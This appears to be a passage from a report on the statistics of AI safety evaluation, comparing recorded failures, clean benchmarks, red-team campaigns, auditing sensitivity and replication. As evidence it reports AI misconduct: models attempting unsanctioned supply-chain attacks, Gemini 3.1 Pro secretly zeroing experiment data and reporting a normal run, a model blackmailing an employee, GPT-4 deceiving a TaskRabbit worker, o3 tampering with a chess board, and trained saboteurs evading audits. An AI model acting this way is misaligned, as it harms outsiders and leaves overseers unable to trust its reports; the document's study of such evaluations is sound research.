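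Full realism can also put outsiders at risk. UK AISI therefore simulated everything when it later tested another model for the same behaviour, as its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains. This protected outsiders but made the result harder to interpret. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32 percent of runs, and in 89 percent it wrote in its reasoning that the tool results were fabricated. Its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, but the rate might have been different on the real internet.

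## What a recorded failure and a clean benchmark each establish

Mythos 5's attack on a real software project would fill one cell of an audit table. Most such cells give one example without recording how many attempts it took, but here the counts are known. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) reports 122 runs of the exercise across several models. In 10 of them, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. If Anthropic counted the same way, 9 of those 10 were among Mythos 5's 43 runs and 1 was among the other models' 79.

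The example proves that Mythos 5 can do this. The counts show that it did something of this kind in about a fifth of its runs (the true rate could plausibly be from 11 to 35 percent), and that such behavior was much less common in the other models. These rates apply only to this exercise, and UK AISI saw no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

A typical benchmark result gives a count but no example, such as "no harmful answers to the 520 prompts in AdvBench". A result like this and a recorded failure support different claims.

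| Claim | One reproduced failure, attempts not counted | No failures in 520 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour is possible | Yes, under the recorded conditions | Almost no evidence either way |
| It is frequent | No evidence without a count | Evidence against, for prompts of this sort |
| It is absent | Disproved | Not shown, since it may only be rare |
| This model is worse than another | Only if both models faced an equally good search | Only if the other model failed often enough on the same test |

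### The argument against anecdotes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, relies too much on striking examples. The paper compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach human language to apes.

The best-known ape was Washoe, a chimpanzee who learned 132 signs from the psychologists Allen and Beatrix Gardner. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which seemed to show that she could combine words to express something new. Similar stories about other apes convinced many researchers that they were close to a breakthrough. Then Herb Terrace, who had hoped for the same result, recorded every interaction between his chimpanzee Nim and the trainers and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising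 it. Nim's 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange, with no grammar, which suggested that he was signing more or less at random until the food arrived. Funding collapsed after Terrace published his results.

The argument about AI has roughly five premises:

1. Anyone who observes an agent for long enough will see some behaviour that looks remarkable, even if it happened by chance.
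2. Researchers choose which examples to report. Ambition or sincere worry about AI can lead them to pick the most dramatic ones.
3. The researchers' own prompts may have produced the behaviour, as the trainers' cues did with Nim.
4. An example doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs, or how often it would occur if the model had no tendency to scheme. It therefore can't distinguish a stable tendency from an accident.
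5. Journalists and other researchers repeat the example without its caveats.

Summerfield and colleagues conclude that strong claims should not be based on examples alone. They recommend that researchers also report how often and under what circumstances they saw the behaviour, and preferably analyse the results statistically.

The main example comes from OpenAI's GPT-4 system card. The model reportedly tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block bots, and deceived the worker by posing as a blind person. People who retell this story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model. OpenAI has not published the prompts or the transcript, so outsiders cannot check whether the researcher also hinted at the lie.

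A count doesn't solve the problem if it includes the wrong things. In a study of models playing against a strong chess program, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board state in 74 percent of games, and Summerfield and colleagues accept this as evidence of cheating. But the study's definition of a hack also included unexpected moves because they might be attempts to confuse the opponent, though they might also just be bad moves.

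The researchers anticipate the objection that a single example is enough when the worst case would be catastrophic. They answer with a tennis player who calls an opponent's serve out when it was in. The player may be a cheat or may have misjudged one ball, and only further calls can show which. This is a good answer for predicting what the player will do next. It's less convincing for a model about to control something dangerous, because one failure might then be unacceptable whatever caused it.

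The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. The second and third give reasons for suspicion, but they don't show that any particular result is wrong. The comparison with apes is also limited, because Terrace spent long hours with video recordings, whereas researchers with access to a model can rerun the same scenario hundreds of times and change one sentence of the prompt. If they publish an example without saying how often it occurs, it's usually because they chose not to count.

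### The case for existence proofs

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who worked on four of the criticised studies, agreed with much of this in a reply. He accepted that claims about how likely a model is to misbehave need counts and control conditions, since almost any model will misbehave if told to. But he distinguished these claims from two other kinds.

One demonstration may be enough to show that a model can carry out an elaborate deception, if it could hardly have done so by accident. Hubinger warned that researchers can easily overestimate how sophisticated a behaviour is, so he still considered controls important for claims about capability, though not always critical.

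Red teaming aims to disprove a universal claim, such as "this model always follows its developer's specification", and one counterexample is enough, however long the search took. Hubinger's example was an Anthropic study in which a model discovered an employee's affair and used it for blackmail. Summerfield and colleagues had objected that the scenario put strong pressure on the model and blocked other ways to reach its goal, which they said the study admitted in supplementary material. Hubinger replied that the study was prominently presented as a stress test and did not claim to represent normal use.

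Hubinger is right that a counterexample counts even if nobody knows how often the behavior occurs, but it has to be a real counterexample. If the instructions in a scenario amount to a request for blackmail, the model has shown obedience rather than a hidden motive, and developers would need a different remedy. Controls therefore matter in red teaming too. Running the scenario again without the pressure or the conflicting goal helps researchers identify what failed.

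Few people believe that any current model always behaves as intended, so one more recorded failure matters mainly if it is severe, unfamiliar or easy to repeat. The two sides disagree less about evidence than they seem to. Summerfield and colleagues accept that examples can reveal risks and worst cases, and their institute published the Mythos 5 incident and then followed it up with replays. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such observations as important evidence of alignment failures even when the model's reasoning suggests that it believed it was in a simulation.

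Average scores can miss sabotage that appears in individual transcripts. In an experiment at Anthropic, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, but did not train them to hide it from auditors. They ran an automated audit of these models and two benign ones with the settings of a real pre-release check, producing about 2,100 transcripts from some 700 scenarios. Only one saboteur clearly stood out in the average scores. The other two scored no worse than the benign models, even though in some transcripts they plainly committed sabotage or stated that they intended to.

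A researcher who didn't know which models were which then read some of the highest-scoring transcripts. He correctly identified all five models within the two hours allowed. The averages had failed because all five models misbehaved in minor ways, which obscured the few decisive transcripts. All three saboteurs would have stood out on averages alone if compared with the ordinary Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved much less.

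In the same audit, one of the benign models, acting as a monitor, wrote a clearly false report. That made it reasonable to suspect the model, but the researcher read more of its transcripts, found no further clear cases of sabotage, and put the chance that it was a saboteur below 50 percent.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) combine both kinds of evidence in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. They searched for failures in simulated workplaces, presented the clearest transcripts, and then ran each scenario 20 times per model. In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment at a fictional AI laboratory, secretly replaced the data with zeros, and reported that the run had gone normally. It committed covert sabotage in 11 of its 20 runs, so the published transcript did not show a rare event. Kimi K2.6 did so once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs combined.

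Those zeros provide limited reassurance because each of the ten models had only 20 runs. A model that sabotages the experiment 10 percent of the time would still have about a 12 percent chance of showing no sabotage in 20 runs. Lynch and colleagues also warn that they had refined the scenario mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A low rate for another model may mean only that they hadn't found a version of the scenario that would lead it to sabotage the experiment.

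### What a clean benchmark rules out

Kaur, who works in the research group of the security company APIsec, calculated what evaluators can conclude when a benchmark finds no harm. Suppose that each prompt independently has the same probability *p* of producing a harmful answer. The probability of no harmful answers to *n* prompts is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

To find an upper bound, set this probability to 5 percent and solve for *p*. For 520 prompts, this gives

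*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/520) ≈ 0.0057,

or 0.57 percent, which is about one in 174. If the true rate were any higher, a clean result would occur less than 5 percent of the time. There is a convenient shortcut, the "rule of three", which divides 3 by the number of prompts and here gives 0.58 percent.

The bound is useful, but a model within it could still do a good deal of harm. A model that fails on 0.1 percent of such requests has a 59 percent chance of a clean result (0.999⁵²⁰). The table shows this chance for other failure rates and benchmark sizes.

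| True rate of harm | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

Evaluators need 2,995 prompts to keep the chance of wrongly passing a model with a 0.1 percent failure rate below 5 percent. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100. For a failure rate of 1 percent, 299 prompts are enough, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many. These calculations assume independent prompts and do not apply to requests unlike those in the benchmark.

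Whether a bound of 0.57 percent is good enough depends on how many people use the model. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries to get the expected number of failures. A million requests like those in the benchmark could lead to up to 5,700 harmful answers without contradicting the clean result. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that even a one-in-a-billion failure can occur many times when more than a billion people run agents continuously.

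Kaur argues that for very rare harms, evaluators should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence. If a model's harm rate is either some value below about 0.0014 percent or half that value, a clean result on 100,000 prompts less than doubles the odds in favour of the lower rate.

Importance sampling may get around part of this limit. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes an altered version of the target model that gives harmful answers more often. Evaluators sample answers from that version, then weight each harmful one by how much less likely the original model was to write it. Suppose half of the altered model's answers are harmful, and the original model is 10,000 times less likely to produce each of those. The estimated rate for the original is then 0.5 × 0.0001, or 0.005 percent, and evaluators could find it with a few hundred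 samples.

Kaur says that a search method whose required effort grows more slowly as harms become rarer would move the limit, and this method is a plausible candidate. But it estimates how often a model fails on a given prompt, so someone still has to think of the dangerous prompt. It also requires access to the probabilities that the original and altered models assign to each answer, and it will underestimate the risk if the altered model rarely produces the kind of harmful answer that the original would.

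### Likelihood ratios for no harm and for one harm

An upper bound uses one hypothesis at a time. A likelihood ratio compares two, by dividing the probability of a result under one hypothesis by its probability under the other. Let *p*₁ be a higher rate of harm that would worry the evaluators and *p*₂ a lower rate that they would accept. For a clean result, the ratio is

LR₀ = [(1 − *p*₁) / (1 − *p*₂)]ⁿ.

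The probability of exactly one harmful answer is *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, because any of the *n* prompts could be the one that fails. When we divide the two probabilities, the *n* in front cancels, leaving

LR₁ = (*p*₁ / *p*₂) × [(1 − *p*₁) / (1 − *p*₂)]ⁿ⁻¹.

A ratio above 1 favours the higher rate, and below 1 the lower. With 520 prompts, comparing a rate of 0.1 percent with one of 0.05 percent gives LR₀ = 0.77 and LR₁ = 1.54. The clean result favours the lower rate by only 1.3 to 1, which is very weak evidence. Kaur's figures for these ratios are correct, and the table compares other pairs of rates.

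| Rates compared | No harm in 520 prompts | Exactly one harm in 520 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 13.7 to 1 for the lower rate | 6.8 to 1 for the lower rate |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | 3.7 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.8 to 1 for the lower rate |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.3 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.5 to 1 for the higher rate |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 1.03 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.9 to 1 for the higher rate |

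In the first row, the single harmful answer favours the safer hypothesis by almost seven to one, although most people would take it as evidence that the model is less safe. The expected number of harmful answers to 520 prompts is about 5.2 at a 1 percent rate and 2.6 at a 0.5 percent rate. One is closer to the second figure, and its probability is 2.8 percent under the higher rate and 19.3 percent under the lower one. The evidence favours the 1 percent rate only if the benchmark produces at least four harmful answers.

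For rarer harms, a single harmful answer does suggest a higher rate. At a rate of 0.1 percent, evaluators expect about half a harmful answer across the benchmark's 520 prompts, so one is slightly more than expected. If one possible rate is twice the other, exactly one harmful answer favours the higher rate when that rate is below about 0.27 percent. Above that, it favours the lower rate.

A likelihood ratio shows which of two hypotheses fits the result better, but both may fit badly. A clean result, meaning no harm in 520 prompts, has a probability of 0.5 percent if the true rate of harm is 1 percent, and 7.4 percent if the true rate is 0.5 percent. Both probabilities are low, so a clean result is reason to suspect that the true rate is below 0.5 percent. Kaur states that a clean AdvBench run supports a tenfold shift towards safety for a harm with a 1 percent rate. This is correct only when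 the 1 percent hypothesis is compared with the 0.5 percent hypothesis.

The strength of the evidence from one harmful answer also depends on which rates the evaluators compare. If one rate is only twice the other, a single harmful answer can never favour the higher one by more than two to one. If the evaluators compare 0.1 percent with 0.001 percent, rather than with 0.05 percent, the same answer favours the higher rate by about 60 to 1. A company therefore learns little from one failure if it wants to know whether a new model has halved a risk, but a lot if it believed the risk was practically zero.

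Kaur says that how strong the evidence must be depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two hypotheses about its failure rate seemed equally likely before testing, the result must favour the lower rate by at least 100 to 1 to justify release. If the two rates are 1 percent and 0.5 percent, this takes 915 prompts without a failure. If they are 0.1 percent and 0.05 percent, it takes 9,204.

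### When the failure came from a search

These ratios assume that evaluators fixed the number of prompts in advance. But the person who wrote a table entry has often kept trying until something went wrong. If a tester is willing to make up to 2,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one failure is more than 99.9 percent whether the failure rate is 1 percent or 0.5 percent. Finding one therefore gives practically no evidence about which rate is right.

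The tester can recover some of that evidence by recording the number of attempts. If the first failure came on attempt 520, it favours the lower rate by 6.8 to 1, the same ratio as one harm in a 520-prompt benchmark. If it came on attempt 20, it favours the higher rate by 1.8 to 1. These ratios are only a rough guide, because testers learn from earlier attempts and so their chance of success changes. They can't be calculated at all from an entry that says only "the model revealed a customer's address", because it leaves out the number of attempts.

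A recorded failure is evidence that the model can produce the output. The strength of this evidence, measured by the likelihood ratio, depends on how often the procedure would report a failure that never happened, for example because the judge mistook an invented address for a real one. If that chance is 1 percent, and the procedure would certainly detect the ability if the model had it, the report favours "it can" over "it can't" by 100 to 1. A clean benchmark provides almost no evidence on this question, because a model that can produce the output but rarely does would usually pass too.

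Kaur rejects comparing the 100 to 1 figure for an example with the 1.3 to 1 figure for a clean benchmark result, because the first concerns whether a behaviour is possible and the second concerns its frequency. The gap is about eighteenfold in bits, the scale Kaur uses, but on this view it does not show that examples are far better evidence than benchmarks.

### Why a failed attack campaign is one trial

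Red-teaming reports sometimes state that experts tried hundreds of attacks and none succeeded. Kaur explains that such a campaign counts as one trial in the formula for a clean benchmark, not hundreds. An expert who chooses each attack after seeing the last answer is following one line of thought, so if the expert has overlooked a weakness, the hundredth attempt is likely to miss it too. A second trial needs a different attacker, or at least no information carried over from the first.

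One trial can still be strong evidence. Let *q*₁ be the probability that the campaign succeeds against an unsafe model and *q*₀ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptably safe one. For a failed campaign, the likelihood ratio is

(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀).

If a campaign succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models (*q*₁ = 0.9) and 10 percent of safe ones (*q*₀ = 0.1), one failed campaign favours safety by 9 to 1. A benchmark comparing model failure rates of 0.1 and 0.05 percent would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence. But if the campaign succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 85 percent of safe ones, five independent failed campaigns favour safety by only (0.15/0.10)⁵, or 7.6 to 1. A high success rate doesn't make an attack useful for telling models apart if it succeeds against safe and unsafe models alike.

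Kaur's arithmetic is right here too, but one table's caption overstates the difference between these two results as two orders of magnitude. The table gives 3.17 bits for the single good campaign and 2.92 bits for the five poor ones together, a little over a fivefold difference per campaign.

Evaluators need a positive control to estimate *q*₁. They run the same campaign on a model they know has the weakness to see whether it finds anything. They also need a model without the weakness to estimate *q*₀. Kaur reports that laboratories often build models that could serve as positive controls but almost never publish how often their procedures detect the weakness.

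The three saboteurs and two benign models at Anthropic served as such controls. Detecting all three saboteurs is encouraging, but with so few cases the true detection rate could be as low as 37 percent. At that rate, a clean audit would be only 1.6 times as likely for a benign model as for a saboteur, even if the auditors never accused a benign model. The saboteurs were also easy to detect because nobody had trained them to conceal anything. A model that recognises the audit and behaves well during it would lower the detection rate further. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

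An automated system described in Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had trained into test models. If we take 70 percent as its detection rate and assume no false alarms, the system is about 3.3 times (1/0.3) as likely to find nothing when such a behaviour is absent as when it is present. Finding nothing is therefore modest evidence of absence, and only for behaviours similar to the ten tested.

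Failures found by other means can serve as an unplanned check on an assessment's sensitivity. METR (2026), an independent evaluation group, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. METR noted some minor cases of misaligned behaviour that the assessment had not caught, and suspected there might be others. These cases gave a reason to put less weight on the absence of serious findings.

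### Claims that one model is worse than another

Comparing two models takes much more data than putting a bound on one model's rate of harmful answers. Kaur calculates that evaluators need about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 1 percent and 0.5 percent. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the chance is 22.6 percent. If model A gives no harmful answers and model B gives three, that is weak evidence that B is worse, because all three would come from B one time in eight even if the models were equally safe.

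Larger differences between models are easier to see. When Khan and Hadfield-Menell changed the benchmark and the scoring, the safest and least safe of the 13 models tested mostly kept their ranks. Gemma-2-IT was always among the three safest. The ranks of seven models, mostly in the middle, varied more, with standard deviations of 1.3 to 2.6 places, compared with at most 0.78 for the other six. A buyer who has ruled out the worst models will usually be choosing among those whose order is least certain.

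Newly written attacks can rank models very differently from existing tests. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compared a combined score from nine existing safety tests with results on freshly generated adversarial prompts. The two rankings were practically unrelated (Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, was −0.016), and models moved by almost seven places on average. Fixed benchmarks may still be informative, because the combined score mixed tests of whether models refuse harmful requests with tests that run moderation classifiers on the models' output. Some models with strong safety behaviour scored low on the second kind of test because they produced little for the classifiers to flag. The paper recommends reporting the two kinds separately.

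Table entries are also hard to compare because, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes, open-ended red teaming changes the cases as attackers discover new ones. If testers spend a week on one model and an afternoon on another, the first will probably have the more alarming entries. Equal time helps but isn't always enough, because a method developed on the first model may work better on that model. Testers can check for this by developing attacks on each model separately and then trying every attack on both.

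### Two models in opposite orders

Suppose an online shop is considering models X and Y for two jobs: answering customers' questions in a chat and issuing refunds without asking an employee. The shop has a benchmark of 2,000 harmful chat requests and an audit table from testers who spent a day trying to make each model refund the wrong person.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark: harmful answers to 2,000 requests | 2 (0.1%) | 30 (1.5%) |
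| Audit table: refund to the wrong person | Found and reproduced, using a forged message from a manager | Not found |
| Safer model by this evidence | By the benchmark | By the table |

The shop should use the benchmark to choose a model for the chat. If it expects 50,000 harmful requests a year, similar in kind and severity to those in the test, it can expect about 50 harmful answers from X and 750 from Y. The difference between 2 and 30 harmful answers in the test is too large to be luck. The refund failure is irrelevant here because the chat model can't pay anyone.

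For refunds, the table is the better guide. The shop doesn't know how often the forged message works, but a thief who discovers it can keep sending it until it does. An average over 2,000 chat requests, none involving a payment, gives no reason to expect that the message will rarely work.

The shop still has to decide how much to trust "not found" for model Y. Suppose the testers ran the same one-day campaign on five other models with this weakness and found it in four, and that they never report it in a model that doesn't have it. Finding nothing is then five times as likely if Y lacks the weakness as if Y has it. If the shop started out thinking there was a 50% chance that Y had the weakness, that chance is now one in six. The shop might accept that risk for refunds of up to $20 but not for refunds of up to $2,000.

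The shop could also change the job so that an employee has to approve every refund and can check that the manager really sent the message. X's known weakness would then matter much less, and the shop could reasonably use X for both jobs.

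## Repeating an evaluation and separating the sources of variance

The shop's choice between models X and Y depends on one benchmark run and one day of attacks on each model. Repeating the tests would give somewhat different numbers. How much they change, and what the change means, depends on which parts of the evaluation stay the same.

### Three ways to repeat an evaluation

| Test | What stays the same | What changes | What a failure suggests |
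|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Team, code, prompts, model version, settings and judge | Chance in the answers, and anything outside the team's control | The result was partly luck, or the model or its host has changed |
| Rebuild | The procedure, as far as the published report describes it | The team and its code | The report leaves out a choice that matters, or one team made a mistake |
| New design | The question | Prompts, judge and often the method of elicitation | The result holds only for the original prompts or judge, or the two designs measure different things |

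When a second team rebuilds an evaluation and gets a different result, the difference is hard to interpret unless the original team can reproduce its own result. If the original team's reruns range from 5 to 25 percent, a result of 20 percent from the second team doesn't show that anything is missing from the original report.

Evaluators also have to decide in advance how large a difference between runs counts as a failure to replicate. Suppose two runs of the same test give 5 and 9 harmful answers out of 100. The difference is 4 percentage points, but its standard error is about 3.6 points, so the runs are compatible.

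Auditors can apply all three tests to an audit table. To rerun a cell, they send the saved prompts to the same model several more times and grade the answers without seeing the old grades. For a rebuild, another auditor receives the row's definition, the probes, the settings and the grading rule, and fills in the cell independently. For a new design, a second team receives only the question, such as whether the model helps a stranger find a private person's home, and writes its own probes. The two auditors who entered "not found" and "frequent" for that row had in effect used two designs, so their disagreement doesn't show that either result would fail a rerun.

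The meaning of a failed replication also depends on the claim in the cell. If a model revealed an address once and then refuses in ten reruns, the saved exchange still proves that it happened. A behaviour with a 5 percent chance of appearing in each run would be absent from all ten reruns about 60 percent of the time. The same ten refusals would be strong evidence against a cell that says "frequent". If the cell says "not found", reruns that also find nothing are only weak support, because a new team may have a better probe.

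### Joint tests by government institutes

In October and November 2024, government institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested the same openly available model, Llama-3.1 405B, on the same benchmarks. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science), describes the results. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. But the model scored 89.9 percent in Singapore's test, 94.8 percent in the UK's and 96.4 percent in the US's.

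The institutes shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to differences in how their programs extracted the final answer and how much text they let the model write, which a reader could not have worked out from the three scores alone. After the corrections, Singapore's score was 96.2 percent. This was about as easy as rebuilding an evaluation can be, because the questions had correct answers and the teams met every week.

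On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts for the same model. It scored 73.3 with the UK's prompt, 77.5 with Singapore's and 82.7 with that of the US, which had put extra work into its instructions and asked for step-by-step reasoning. The scores differed because the model received different amounts of help, not because any institute had made a mistake.

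Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) came closer to rebuilding a risk evaluation in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*. The Singaporean and Korean institutes agreed on 12 office and customer-service tasks in which an agent could leak sensitive data without anyone attacking it. They used the same three agent models, the same judge model and the same written criteria, but each institute built its own testing software. Every agent attempted every task ten times in each institute's software. The table shows the percentage of runs that met all the safety criteria and the percentage that met all the criteria for doing the task correctly.

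| Tasks written by | Agent | Fully safe, Singapore's software | Fully safe, Korea's software | Fully correct, Singapore's software | Fully correct, Korea's software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 51.7 | 56.7 | 38.3 | 41.7 |
| Singapore | B | 100.0 | 98.3 | 58.3 | 35.0 |
| Singapore | C | 55.0 | 47.5 | 50.0 | 43.3 |
| Korea | A | 46.4 | 40.0 | 71.4 | 70.0 |
| Korea | B | 60.0 | 52.9 | 74.5 | 66.7 |
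| Korea | C | 36.5 | 38.0 | 65.4 | 50.0 |

Baek and colleagues conclude that results are difficult to reproduce with independently built software, even on the same tasks. The correctness rates support this, as agent B's rate on the Singaporean tasks differed by 23 points. The safety rates agreed better, differing by at most 7.5 points, which chance could produce with 50 to 60 runs per rate. Agent B was the safest in all four comparisons, but the order of A and C changed on the Singaporean tasks.

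The agreement on safety is a little weaker than it looks because the judge skipped a safety criterion if the agent never reached the step where it could leak anything. For agent C on the Korean tasks, the judge skipped 19.1 percent of these criteria in Korea's software and 2.5 percent in Singapore's, so the two safety rates partly cover different situations. Singapore also excluded 17 runs that reached its step limit.

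The judge probably explains little of the variation. People checked a tenth of the runs and agreed with the judge on 99.3 percent of the criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6 percent in Korea's. But the institutes set different limits on run length, connected the simulated user differently, and used different mixes of live and imitation tools. Because these all differed at once, we can't tell from the results which of them mattered.

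### What makes repetition difficult

A company can update a hosted model without changing its name, or withdraw it. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes says that hardware and quantization (storing a model's numbers less precisely to save memory) may also change a result. If a rerun a month later gives a different rate, evaluators need to tell whether the model changed or the difference is due to chance. They can test a downloadable model on their own computers both times. If its rate stays the same while the hosted model's rate moves by more than chance would explain, the company has probably changed something.

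Random sampling can make results vary even when the model stays the same. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report a larger test by members of the network, in which two openly available models attempted each of the 79 hacking tasks in the Intercode benchmark ten times. One model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 45 of the tasks (57 percent), and the other did so for 39 (49 percent). If each model had attempted these tasks only once, chance would have determined which ones were recorded as solved.

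The uncertainty in the success rates fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. This is roughly as expected, because the standard error from chance shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. Compared with a single run, five runs reduce it by 55 percent and ten runs by 68 percent. In a separate part of the exercise, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, each model attempted each of the 156 tasks only once in each language. Seah and colleagues warn that a difference of two percentage points in that part amounts to about three tasks.

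Without logs, evaluators may mistake a fault in the test for a stable result. Both models failed one Intercode task in all ten attempts, and a rerun would have produced the same failures. The transcripts showed that the agent could not download a required file from inside the test environment, although the file opened normally in a web browser. In another task, four of ten attempts failed because the prompt named a file "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py".

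Outsiders can't reproduce an evaluation exactly if its prompts are undisclosed, but publishing the prompts lets developers train their models on them. Kaur suggests that independent bodies hold unpublished test sets under controlled access. Such a body could rerun a test on request, though outsiders would still have to trust its choice of prompts.

Repetition also costs money. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) note in *HiBayES* that a single task in some benchmarks can cost hundreds of dollars in computation. At $200 a task, ten runs of a 100-task benchmark would cost $200,000. Evaluators who can't afford to repeat everything need to know which repetitions would reduce the error most.

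### Crossing wordings, judges and runs

A crossed design can separate the effect of wording from the effect of the judge. The evaluators prepare several wordings of the same requests, choose several judges, and test every combination several times. Unless every judge grades every wording, the evaluators can't tell a strict judge from a wording that produces high rates. This was the problem when Zhang divided 12 judge prompts among three judge models.

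The simplest statistical model treats the result of each run as a sum:

result = overall rate + effect of the wording + effect of the judge + chance.

Let σ_w, σ_j and σ_e be the standard deviations of the last three terms. If the effects are independent, averaging over *W* wordings divides the variance from wording by *W*, and averaging over *J* judges divides the variance from judges by *J*. With *R* runs of each combination there are *W* × *J* × *R* runs in total, so the variance of the mean is

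σ_w²/*W* + σ_j²/*J* + σ_e²/(*W* × *J* × *R*).

Suppose the standard deviations are 8 percentage points for wording, 6 for judges and 20 for single runs, where a run is one pass through a small set of requests. If the set had five requests, each with a 30 percent chance of a harmful answer, the share of harmful answers would have a standard deviation of about 20 points from run to run. The table compares four ways of arranging the test.

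| Wordings | Judges | Runs per combination | Total runs | Variance from wording | Variance from judges | Variance from chance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 64 | 36 | 4 | 10.2 |
| 10 | 2 | 5 | 100 | 6.4 | 18 | 4 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 2 | 50 | 1,000 | 6.4 | 18 | 0.4 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 2 | 100 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 4 | 4.2 |

With one wording and one judge, the standard error is 10.2 points. A team that looked only at the spread of its 100 runs would calculate 20/√100, or 2 points, and be far too confident. Using ten wordings and two judges roughly halves the standard error without adding runs. Most of the remaining variance comes from the judges, so ten times as many runs would barely reduce the error. Using five judges would reduce it more, even with only two runs for each combination of wording and judge.

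Evaluators can save money by having both judges grade the same answers. In the second row, this would take 50 runs of the model instead of 100. If all the chance variation comes from the model's answers, the standard error rises only from 5.3 to 5.7 points.

The standard deviations must be estimated from data, and the raw spread overstates them. In the second row, the average for each wording covers only ten runs, so those averages would have a variance of about 104, of which 400/10 = 40 is chance. Subtracting that leaves 64, the true variance between wordings. Using two judges reduces the error, but two are far too few to measure how much judges vary, since the 95 percent interval for their standard deviation would run from about half the observed value to 32 times it.

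The formula also assumes that the wordings and judges represent a wider set that the evaluators care about. If a regulator requires one particular judge and wants to know only what that judge would find, differences between judges do not matter, and the standard error for ten wordings and 100 runs is 3.2 points. A wording may affect some judges more than others, which adds another term to the variance.

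Comparing two models can be easier than measuring one, because if both get the same wordings and judges, anything that raises both rates equally cancels out. With the second row's design, the standard error of the difference would be 2.8 points, compared with 7.5 if each model had its own wordings and judges. The real figure would be higher than 2.8, because wordings and judges don't affect all models equally, as the changes in ranking in earlier experiments showed.

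### Fixed questions and the wider population

The requests are another source of variance. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), NIST report AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is its performance on the wider population of similar questions.

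For rates of harm, the gap between the two depends on how the failures are spread across prompts. Suppose two models each give harmful answers 5 percent of the time on a benchmark of 100 prompts, and evaluators run every prompt ten times. The first model always fails on the same 5 prompts and never on the other 95. The second has a 5 percent chance of failing each time it answers any prompt.

| | Standard error for these 100 prompts | Standard error for similar prompts |
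|---|---|---|
| Always fails on the same 5 prompts | 0 | 2.2 points |
| Fails on any prompt 5 percent of the time | 0.7 points | 0.7 points |

More runs would make the second model's figures more precise, but the evaluators need more prompts to learn anything new about the first model. As in the ARENA example, the standard error for similar prompts includes both variation between prompts and chance variation in repeated answers. For the fixed benchmark, it includes only the chance variation.

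Evaluators commonly divide the standard deviation of the scores by √*n*. NIST explains that this gives valid confidence intervals for generalized accuracy but intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy, because it counts differences between the questions as error even though the benchmark's questions are fixed.

Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, which other sciences have long used. A simple version gives each language model an ability and each question a difficulty, and predicts the probability *p* of a correct answer from the difference:

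log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty.

The statistical model is "mixed" because it estimates a separate ability for each language model but treats question difficulties as random draws from a larger population. The researchers applied it to 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (science), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). The estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the ordinary averages, but the intervals were narrower. The extra precision depends on additional assumptions, some of which evaluators can check against the data.

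"Similar questions" means only questions that the same makers might have chosen in the same way, so even a precise estimate of generalized accuracy doesn't apply to customers' ordinary messages.

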